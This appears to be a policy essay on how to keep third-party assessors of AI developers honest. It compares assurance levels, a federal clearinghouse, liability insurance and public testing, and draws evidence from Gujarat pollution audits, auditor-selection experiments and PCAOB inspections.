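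The separation is incomplete, because an IVO tests companies against technical criteria that it wrote itself. An IVO that wants more clients could write easy criteria and then apply them honestly. A back-check that repeated its tests would find nothing wrong, so the state would have to review the criteria too. That review will be difficult while the tests are immature. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* acknowledges that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, whereas real failures may emerge only after hundreds of exchanges with a user.

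### Four levels of assurance

An honest and skilled assessor can still examine the wrong thing. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be safe while a version for its own staff has fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how far to rely on it.

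An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. This can reveal dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not deliberate concealment, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

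An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditor interviews staff across the company, reads records of decisions and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. The auditor also checks that the model examined is the one that customers use. Such an audit can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not trying to deceive anyone.

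At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, monitor the company continuously and may examine any system or decision. They have full access to the models' internal workings and track the company's use of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at several million dollars a year. Somebody other than the company must pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. A company could still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with several other parties.

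AAL-4 is for cases where a company, or a state behind it, has ample resources and is determined to cheat. Several independently selected teams carry out unannounced inspections, take apart sample hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even then, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

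In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The labels would help a buyer such as the hospital tell a three-week test from a thorough investigation. But at both recommended levels the company may still pay its auditor, so the main conflict of interest remains. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to have several sources of revenue, disclose their terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. These rules would make an auditor less dependent on any one client, but the client could still dismiss it.

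The proposal is stronger on access. If a company refuses to hand over information without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. Secure test environments would stop the company from watching the tests and preparing its models for them. Audit findings would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, so a company could not keep citing a clean report on a system it had since changed.

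### A clearinghouse that assigns and pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues leave in place at the lower levels. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect a fee from participating companies, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company could then no longer replace an auditor that reported bad news.

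Pooled funding could also help new auditors enter the market. Many assessors are small and depend heavily on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. A clearinghouse could give them steadier work if enough companies take part.

However, participation is voluntary, so a company could threaten to leave the scheme instead of dismissing its auditor. If five companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the clearinghouse a fifth of its fee income. Companies could therefore put the same pressure on the clearinghouse that they once put on auditors. Congress could remove that threat by making the fee compulsory, but the industry would oppose this much more strongly.

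Political control is a further risk. The Federation of American Scientists says that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason to rely on private auditors under public oversight. But a federal clearinghouse would also be open to partisan influence. An administration that controlled it could send friendly auditors to its allies and hostile ones to its critics. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make this harder, but only if each speciality has several. The European think tank interface recommends that governments use grants and competitions to increase the supply of auditors, while expanding their own capacity to evaluate AI.

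### Insurers with their own money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of certificates. Developers would still choose and pay their assessors, but the assessors would be insurers, who would risk their own capital if they were too lenient.

Insurance changes the honesty condition because an insurer, unlike a certifier, must pay a valid claim even if no one can show that the insurer was careless. The authority therefore does not need to distinguish a dishonest assessment from an honest mistake. A policy can also require the developer to fix a problem before cover begins, and the insurer can raise the premium if the developer does not.

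The design conflicts with Ball's, because a developer that nobody can sue for customer misuse does not need insurance against it. A legislature that adopted both would have to require insurance only for harms outside the legal shield, or narrow the shield so that developers keep some liability for insurers to cover.

Rare disasters are the main difficulty. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer's losses are capped, like any other assessor's, so an insurer with $1 billion to lose would have only a tenth of the financial incentive to insist on precautions that it would have if it bore the full damage. It might also underprice the risk for a long time without finding out. An insurer that ignored the risk completely would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without such a disaster, and could meanwhile take customers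 from more careful insurers.

The insurance industry's capacity could also run out. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors of this in the filing for its stock market listing. Insurers may instead refuse to offer cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford or obtain insurance. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a developer that insurers refuse to cover is effectively banned, whether or not it is dangerous.

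The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it do the same for severe AI risks. Such exercises would make insurers state their assumptions, but they cannot supply the missing record of losses. An AI incident database like the one in aviation could provide that record for smaller losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends creating such a database and licensing IVOs.

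For losses the industry could not afford, *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout (2024) cites government support for terrorism insurance and nuclear power as precedents. He also warns that companies facing liability may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. A federal guarantee would keep insurance available and compensate victims, but if taxpayers pay for everything above $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care how far losses exceed that amount. The government would need to charge more to guarantee riskier developers, so it would have to judge the risk itself.

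*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers fund a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Developers know the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and each would have money at stake in the others' safety. But they would also share an interest in standards that do not slow them down, particularly if taxpayers covered the largest losses. Dattani and Trout both have an interest in the question. They were at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, when they joined Brundage and colleagues in proposing frontier audits.

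### Assessment by the state itself

A public authority could also do the testing with its own staff. In a 2024 study of nine audit regimes, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies, or private assessors they appoint, tend to do more of the testing and judging where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, applies this finding to AI. The finding is evidence of what governments have preferred in other fields, but not that their choices improved safety.

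Public assessors have two advantages in assessing the gravest risks. They do not depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified information, such as data on engineered pathogens, that a private firm may never see. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating the second advantage, since assessors can develop many biological tests without a security clearance. For example, a test of whether a model helps a novice with laboratory problems need not contain classified information.

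The main objection is that public agencies lack the necessary skills. They tend to be cautious with public money and slow to build specialist teams, while private firms can attract experts and experiment with new methods. Thurnherr and colleagues reply that public bodies can acquire expertise over time if they have the resources, and can hire private specialists to develop tests with them. Where harm may come soon and no adequate test exists, they would let whoever can work fastest develop one. An agency could then still make the final judgement without writing every test.

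As for the honesty condition, a public assessor risks little by reporting bad news, because it has no client to lose. But it may also risk little by missing a danger, because it has no licence to forfeit and no rival to replace it. Its incentive to be thorough has to come from professional standards and outside scrutiny. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may also press the agency to go easy on them, which would protect developers as much as a captured private assessor would.

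### Tests of the proposals

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The proposed designs are vulnerable to these failures at different points.

In theory, whole-company audits address the causes of risk better than tests of a single model, because they include internal systems and security. Outcome-based licensing addresses these causes well only if the government chooses outcomes it can observe.

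The proposals cover everyday harms less evenly. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among their risks. Ball concentrates on physical injury and property loss, and would add discrimination only if legislators also protected companies from the matching civil rights claims. Insurers respond to harms that lead to successful claims. A family might sue if the triage tool wrongly sent a patient home, but a job applicant may never learn why a hiring tool rejected them, and so may not sue.

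Ball's legal shield carries the greatest risk of protecting companies instead of the public, because a certificate would block lawsuits even if the audit behind it was lax. Without a shield, a lax audit may mislead buyers, but victims can still sue.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask frontier developers to host outside evaluators inside their companies. They say these evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. An insurer that assesses its own customer would struggle to meet either condition, because it sells the customer a policy and earns the premium only if it finds the risk acceptable. It could instead hire a separate assessor for a fixed fee, payable whatever the assessor found. The assessor would then have no stake in whether the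 developer got cover, and the insurer would still bear the cost of a bad decision.

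## Experiments on who selects and pays the assessor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with private firms that measure pollution from factories. The researchers tested several changes, including paying auditors a fixed fee whatever they found. About half of the factories had to accept an auditor they had neither chosen nor paid.

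### Auditors hired by the factories they measured

The audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, sampled its waste water and smoke, and reported the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

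The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for a false report. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the going price, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

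The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
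- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited only a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

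Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. When the colleges took measurements, they found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

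The auditors probably invented many of their readings, which bunched just below the limit. Real readings could also bunch there if plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, but the colleges' readings did not bunch in the same way. The auditors also reported readings near the limit for some plants that were much cleaner, perhaps because making up a passing number costs less than measuring.

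| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but they did not reduce the number of missing reports. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close plants that didn't file.

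Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% reduction. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were real because the same plants had records of violations.

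The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Those plants had the most reason to fear that an honest report would lead to a shutdown, which helps explain why they were the ones to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

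The same project tested whether the regulator could get similar results by inspecting more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) gives preliminary results for about 960 plants, half of which received extra visits. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year and citations more than doubled, but there was no significant rise in the most costly penalties or fall in pollution. The estimated fall in pollution was about half the fall under the new audit rules. Both estimates are imprecise, so this is weak evidence that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

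The back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, and doing the audits properly cost up to $400 more. Duflo and colleagues value the reduction in pollution at about $7,300 per plant, compared with costs of $1,300. They call these figures far from definitive. They used pollution charges in China and Colombia to value cleaner air and water, and their cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

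### Which part of the package worked

Each plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, though the data allow some inferences. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. Since the same firms did both kinds of audit, the difference did not arise simply because more honest auditors signed up for the new scheme. Extra income cannot explain it either, since a firm could have spent the money on better work for all its clients. The firms changed their reports according to the incentives at each plant.

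The bonus for accuracy probably had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

The results also hint that back-checks matter. During the surprise checks, firms that had recently had a client back-checked began to report more accurately at plants under the old rules, and may have done so because they realised those reports could now be checked too.

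The experiment supports random assignment and the central pool only through an argument about how its parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with a fixed fee. If nobody checked the work, auditors could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard the parts as complements.

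### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

A laboratory experiment can test the parts of such a package separately, though with volunteers in place of professionals. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés modelled the audits that companies commission to find out whether their suppliers behave responsibly. Some participants played firms and others played auditors. Each auditor saw a set of plates, some of them damaged, which gave an imperfect clue to whether the firm was good or bad, and then reported the firm as one or the other. A firm earned more if the auditor reported it as good, and a non-profit organisation earned more if the report was accurate.

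In one version of the game, a firm chose and paid its auditor. In another, it paid an auditor it had not chosen, and in the third, it neither chose nor paid the auditor. The researchers did not run a version in which the firm chose the auditor and somebody else paid.

The experiment was designed to make lying profitable. A false report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token penalty, an expected cost of 1.25 tokens. In the version where firms chose the auditor, the preferred auditor saved 50 tokens in costs. The researchers calculated that honestly reporting that a firm was bad would lower an auditor's chance of being preferred next time from 50% to zero, an expected loss of 25 tokens. A purely selfish auditor would therefore have called every firm good. A second study halved the advantage of being preferred.

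| Share of good reports | First study (100 auditors) | Second study (90 auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chose and paid | 74% | 69% |
| Firm only paid | 60% | 64% |
| Firm did neither | 64% | 62% |

In the first study, auditors were clearly more lenient when the firm had chosen them. In the second, the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a gap remained in the most harmful error, calling a firm good when the plates suggested it was probably bad. Auditors did this 42% of the time when the firm had chosen them and about 20% of the time in the other two versions. Even so, more than half of the auditors chosen by the firm told the truth in this situation, at their own expense.

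Having the firm pay an auditor it had not chosen made no detectable difference. If this holds outside the laboratory, a public authority could let AI developers keep paying for their assessments as long as they no longer chose the assessor. That would be politically easier than finding public money. But each version had only about thirty auditors per study, so a modest effect of payment could have gone undetected. The fee was also fixed and the firm had to click a button to pay it, whereas a real client can haggle, pay late or dispute the bill.

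*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) examined nearly 17,000 real audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. However, suppliers who pay may differ in other ways from those who do not.

Firms in the laboratory shopped for favourable reports, as theory predicts. They could see how often each auditor had given good reports in earlier rounds. Auditors who had done so more than 80% of the time became the preferred auditor in 65% of cases, compared with 34–42% for stricter auditors.

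The auditors had another motive besides future business. The leniency appeared mainly among auditors who said they felt an obligation to the firm, so an assessor may soften a report out of gratitude even if the client never threatens to leave. The researchers found no evidence that being chosen made auditors think better of the firm, so self-deception probably does not explain the leniency. The honesty condition leaves out gratitude, but assignment weakens that motive too, because an assigned assessor does not owe the job to the company.

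Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, studied the same choice for financial audits, using experimental markets in which either a company's manager or an independent third party hired the auditor. When the third party picked auditors at random and told them they were working for the investors, audit quality rose significantly, even though random hiring gives an auditor no commercial reward for good work. Quality rose further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account.

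The first gain came from two changes made together, the new employer and the reminder about whom the auditor served, so the reminder may explain some of it. If so, a public authority could get part of the gain at almost no cost by adding a sentence to the appointment letter. The further gain supports the Gujarat result on bonuses. If an authority can send accurate assessors more jobs, it does not have to pay them more per job.

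### What Gujarat did with the result

The regulator's leadership approved the new rules in 2012. A court order had created the audits, so the court had to agree to any change, and the reform took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee. This arrangement is close to the version of the laboratory game in which the firm pays the assessor but does not choose it.

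Gujarat did not introduce the back-checks as announced. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, which announced the reform, said that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later, 3ie reported that officials were reading the audit reports themselves but nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the cause was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

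Gujarat therefore adopted an untested package. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to arrange a favourable report in advance, but an assigned auditor can still take a bribe or skip the sampling if nobody repeats the measurements. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether audits stayed accurate after 2015.

Other states did not copy even this much. National agencies praised the scheme as a model, and the regulators of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it. As of 2019, both regulators still relied on factories to certify their own compliance. They had no body of outside auditors to assign and no court order to support them. A government that sets up AI assessment from nothing may be in the same position.

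### What carries over to AI

Random assignment, which stops developers from choosing their own assessors, carries over to AI most easily because it works even if no one knows a developer's true risks and experts disagree about how to measure them. It does require enough assessors to choose from, and 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. An AI assessor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex audits of this kind.

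Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same substances at the same outlet, with the same technology and standard procedures. Pollution varies from day to day, but large, repeated gaps between their readings were good evidence that the auditor had cheated. No agreed procedure exists for measuring whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, or whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Two honest assessors may get different results because they ask different questions, score the same answer differently, or are not equally good at drawing out what the model can do. The developer may also have updated the model between the two tests.

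Two honest assessors can reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose the triage tool wrongly sends home 3% of emergency patients, which is also the legal limit, and each assessor tests it on 500 emergency cases. One might count 11 errors and pass the tool, while the other counts 19 and fails it. Their verdicts would differ roughly half the time. If an authority punished the first assessor for passing the tool, every assessor would have a reason to fail borderline products.

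The authority can remove some of these innocent differences by keeping a copy of the exact model version, the test questions and the raw answers. A back-checker can then check whether the assessor ran the tests it claimed to and counted the errors correctly. Whether those were the right tests is harder to settle and needs expert review, and an assessor should not lose money if the reviewers disagree with its choice.

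Comparing many results also helps, because honest errors go in both directions while a lenient assessor errs in the client's favour. Gujarat's bonus formula therefore averaged the gaps between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, but it could use data on several pollutants from many plants. If an assessor of triage tools always understated the error rate by one percentage point, an authority would need nine or ten back-checks of 500 cases each for an 80% chance of detecting it. An assessor of frontier models may not complete that many audits in several years. Results clustered just inside the pass mark could also reveal lenient assessment among hundreds of similar hiring or triage tools, but would be unlikely to do so among a handful of frontier developers.

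The accuracy bonus could do harm where the right answer is disputed. It pays assessors to agree with the back-checker, which in Gujarat was nearly the same as being right. An AI assessor that found a new danger with an unusual test would lose its bonus if the back-checker ran only the usual tests and missed it, so assessors would learn to stick to the usual tests. A bonus is safer for narrow tasks with a checkable answer, such as counting errors on a fixed set of cases.

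An authority could also test assessors by planting faults for them to find, which may be more practical for AI than for factory pollution. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this impractical for pollution because the regulator would have had to ask plants to pollute more. An AI authority could plant a fault in a copy of a model and give the copy to an assessor, without exposing any user to it, and would then know at least one fault the assessor should report.

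Such a test would reveal little about honesty if the assessor could recognise it, so the developer would have to help disguise it as an ordinary job. It would also cover only the kinds of fault that the authority can imagine and build. The experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés does not show how hard assessors will look for faults, because its auditors could not choose how much effort to put into an audit. Much of the cost of an AI assessment comes from finding the evidence, so the authority would still have to make sure that the fee covers a proper search.

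Even accurate reports will not change what developers do unless the authority acts on them. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those that faced closure or the loss of their electricity and water. Plants that exceeded the limits by smaller amounts faced little risk of penalties from the regulator, and their pollution hardly changed.

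## Evidence from company audits, credit ratings and bank supervision

Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. In the United States, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors' work. Companies that issue bonds also choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Government examiners check banks directly, sometimes on site. Nobody set up the audit, rating and banking regimes as experiments, so researchers have looked for accidents of history, such as a rule taking effect at different times for different groups, that separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time.

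### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than twice the audit fee if it reported honestly.

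Andersen had more than 2,000 other listed clients. By DeAngelo's argument, the risk of losing the profits from those clients should have kept it honest. After it emerged that Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, clients left, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and in 2002 it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk may have failed to deter the partners who judged Enron's accounts because they bore only a small part of the loss. The Houston office depended heavily on Enron's fees, while Andersen's collapse destroyed the business of partners who had never worked for Enron.

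Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, designing accounting systems and internal auditing. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The committee's members are directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, in place of the managers whose figures the auditor checks. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.

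The limits on consulting reduce what a client can offer an auditor or take away from it. The audit committee makes the auditor less likely to lose its job over an unfavourable report, because a finance director who dislikes the report can no longer dismiss the auditor alone. Partner rotation is weaker than it looks, because the firm can keep the client indefinitely and so has the same income to protect, no matter which partner signs the report.

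The Act also ended a system in which audit firms reviewed each other. Congress replaced it with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and takes enforcement action against them, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) describes.

### What inspections did to audits

The PCAOB inspects the audit firms with the most listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Because they do not audit the company again, an inspection is cheaper than Gujarat's back-checks, but a bad result means only that the auditor did too little work, and the accounts may still have been right. The equivalent for AI would be to read an assessor's test records without rerunning the tests.

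Inspections began at different times for different auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this difference in timing to test whether investors trusted audited accounts more once inspections began. They measured how far a share price moved when the company announced unexpectedly high or low profits. If investors believe the figures more, the same surprise should move the price further. After inspections began, the response grew by almost 20%, so a surprise that once moved a share price by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%.

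The rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came in at about the same time as PCAOB inspections, and companies may have tightened their accounts after Enron even without them. Gipper and colleagues therefore compared American companies with foreign ones that were listed in the US but had auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. The effect was no larger among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors, and it was stronger among companies that did not have to comply with the Act's costly rule on auditing internal controls. It also appeared among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years, when few other parts of the Act were taking effect.

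This is good evidence that inspections raised investors' confidence, but investors can be wrong. Two of the three authors had also held advisory or research posts at the PCAOB.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the US, but some governments forbid it to inspect auditors in their countries. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. He found no observable difference between the two groups before the inspections started.

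Countries that shut out American inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences may have grown after 2002, but the result held in countries with and without their own audit regulator. Nervous auditors might also issue too many warnings, which would look like better auditing in these data. The fall in profit manipulation makes it less likely that excess warnings fully explain the result.

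The benefits seem to extend to audits that inspectors would not read. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied foreign auditors' non-US-listed clients in 55 countries and found that their audits also improved after the auditor's first inspection. Back-checks in Gujarat may have had a similar effect.

But clients still had power over their auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that inspections improve these audits by making firms correct their procedures. They also explained that firms might resist because better procedures raise fees and lead to more adverse opinions, and they cited research showing that both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor.

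### The PCAOB in 2026

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. By early 2026 it had replaced all but one member. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

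SEC chair Paul Atkins defended the cuts as "a crucial check on the considerable authority that the Board holds" over audit firms (CFO Brew, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*, 2026). Inspectors can be too strict, and audit firms complain of unnecessary paperwork, but some of the other changes are harder to defend on those grounds. The board plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

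In August 2026 the board published remarkably good inspection results for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Big Four together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
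| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between that and the actual rate. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to contest it. The board may then change the findings, after which the firm can appeal to the SEC. Kramer suspects that the new board removed findings that its staff had proposed. He cites the dates of the four reports, which are spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier.

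Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. The inspectors may also have chosen easier audits in 2025, which would lower the rate even if nobody's standards had changed. An outsider cannot tell from the published figures whether the auditors improved or their overseer became more lenient. A PCAOB *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* raises the question of whether falling deficiency rates should justify a smaller budget and staff. If they did, an overseer that inspected less rigorously would find fewer deficiencies and then have less money for inspections.

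The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would have the same weakness if one agency could replace its board and cut its budget. Publishing draft findings with the final ones, perhaps after a delay, would at least let outsiders see what the board had changed.

### Fewer clients, milder audits

Non-profits, universities and local governments that spend large federal grants must hire a private auditor to check how they use the money. They choose the auditor themselves, through competitive bidding. In 2015 the government raised the annual spending threshold for these audits from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about a tenth of the recipients. Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024), in *Contagious Deregulation*, studied what happened to the audits of the larger recipients, whose requirements had not changed.

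They compared auditors that had at least one client below the new threshold with auditors that had no clients below it but at least one slightly above it, between $1 million and $1.5 million. The auditors that stood to lose clients became more lenient with their other clients. Their rate of negative opinions fell by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a 41% drop from the initial rate of 7.2%. Adverse opinions, the most severe kind, fell by 84%. The abstract's claim that these auditors "nearly ceased" to issue negative audits is true only of adverse opinions.

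The two groups had followed the same trend before 2015, which supports a causal interpretation. Hajda and colleagues got similar results when they followed only clients that had large grants both before and after the change, so the departure of badly run small clients does not explain the fall. The main alternative explanation is that the remaining clients behaved better, perhaps because officials had fewer recipients to watch. The study cannot show directly that auditors overlooked misconduct, because the researchers could see only the auditors' opinions, not what the clients had done with the money.

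It is also unclear whether the auditors set out to please clients. They lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average, and may have done less work because they had less income. The difference matters for policy because a higher fee would help an auditor that is short of money, but would not make one that fears losing a client less dependent on that client. There is some evidence of such fear. After a negative opinion, clients that kept their large grants were 11% more likely than average to change auditors, and clients in general were 17% more likely to drop out of the audited group. However, clients in trouble may change auditors for other reasons.

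The researchers built a statistical model of the auditor's decision. In a version they call speculative, they removed the recurring cost of giving a negative opinion, as if the government did the audits itself, and the share of negative opinions rose from 8.2% to 19.1%. This figure is less reliable than the 41% fall because the model attributes anything it cannot otherwise explain to incentives.

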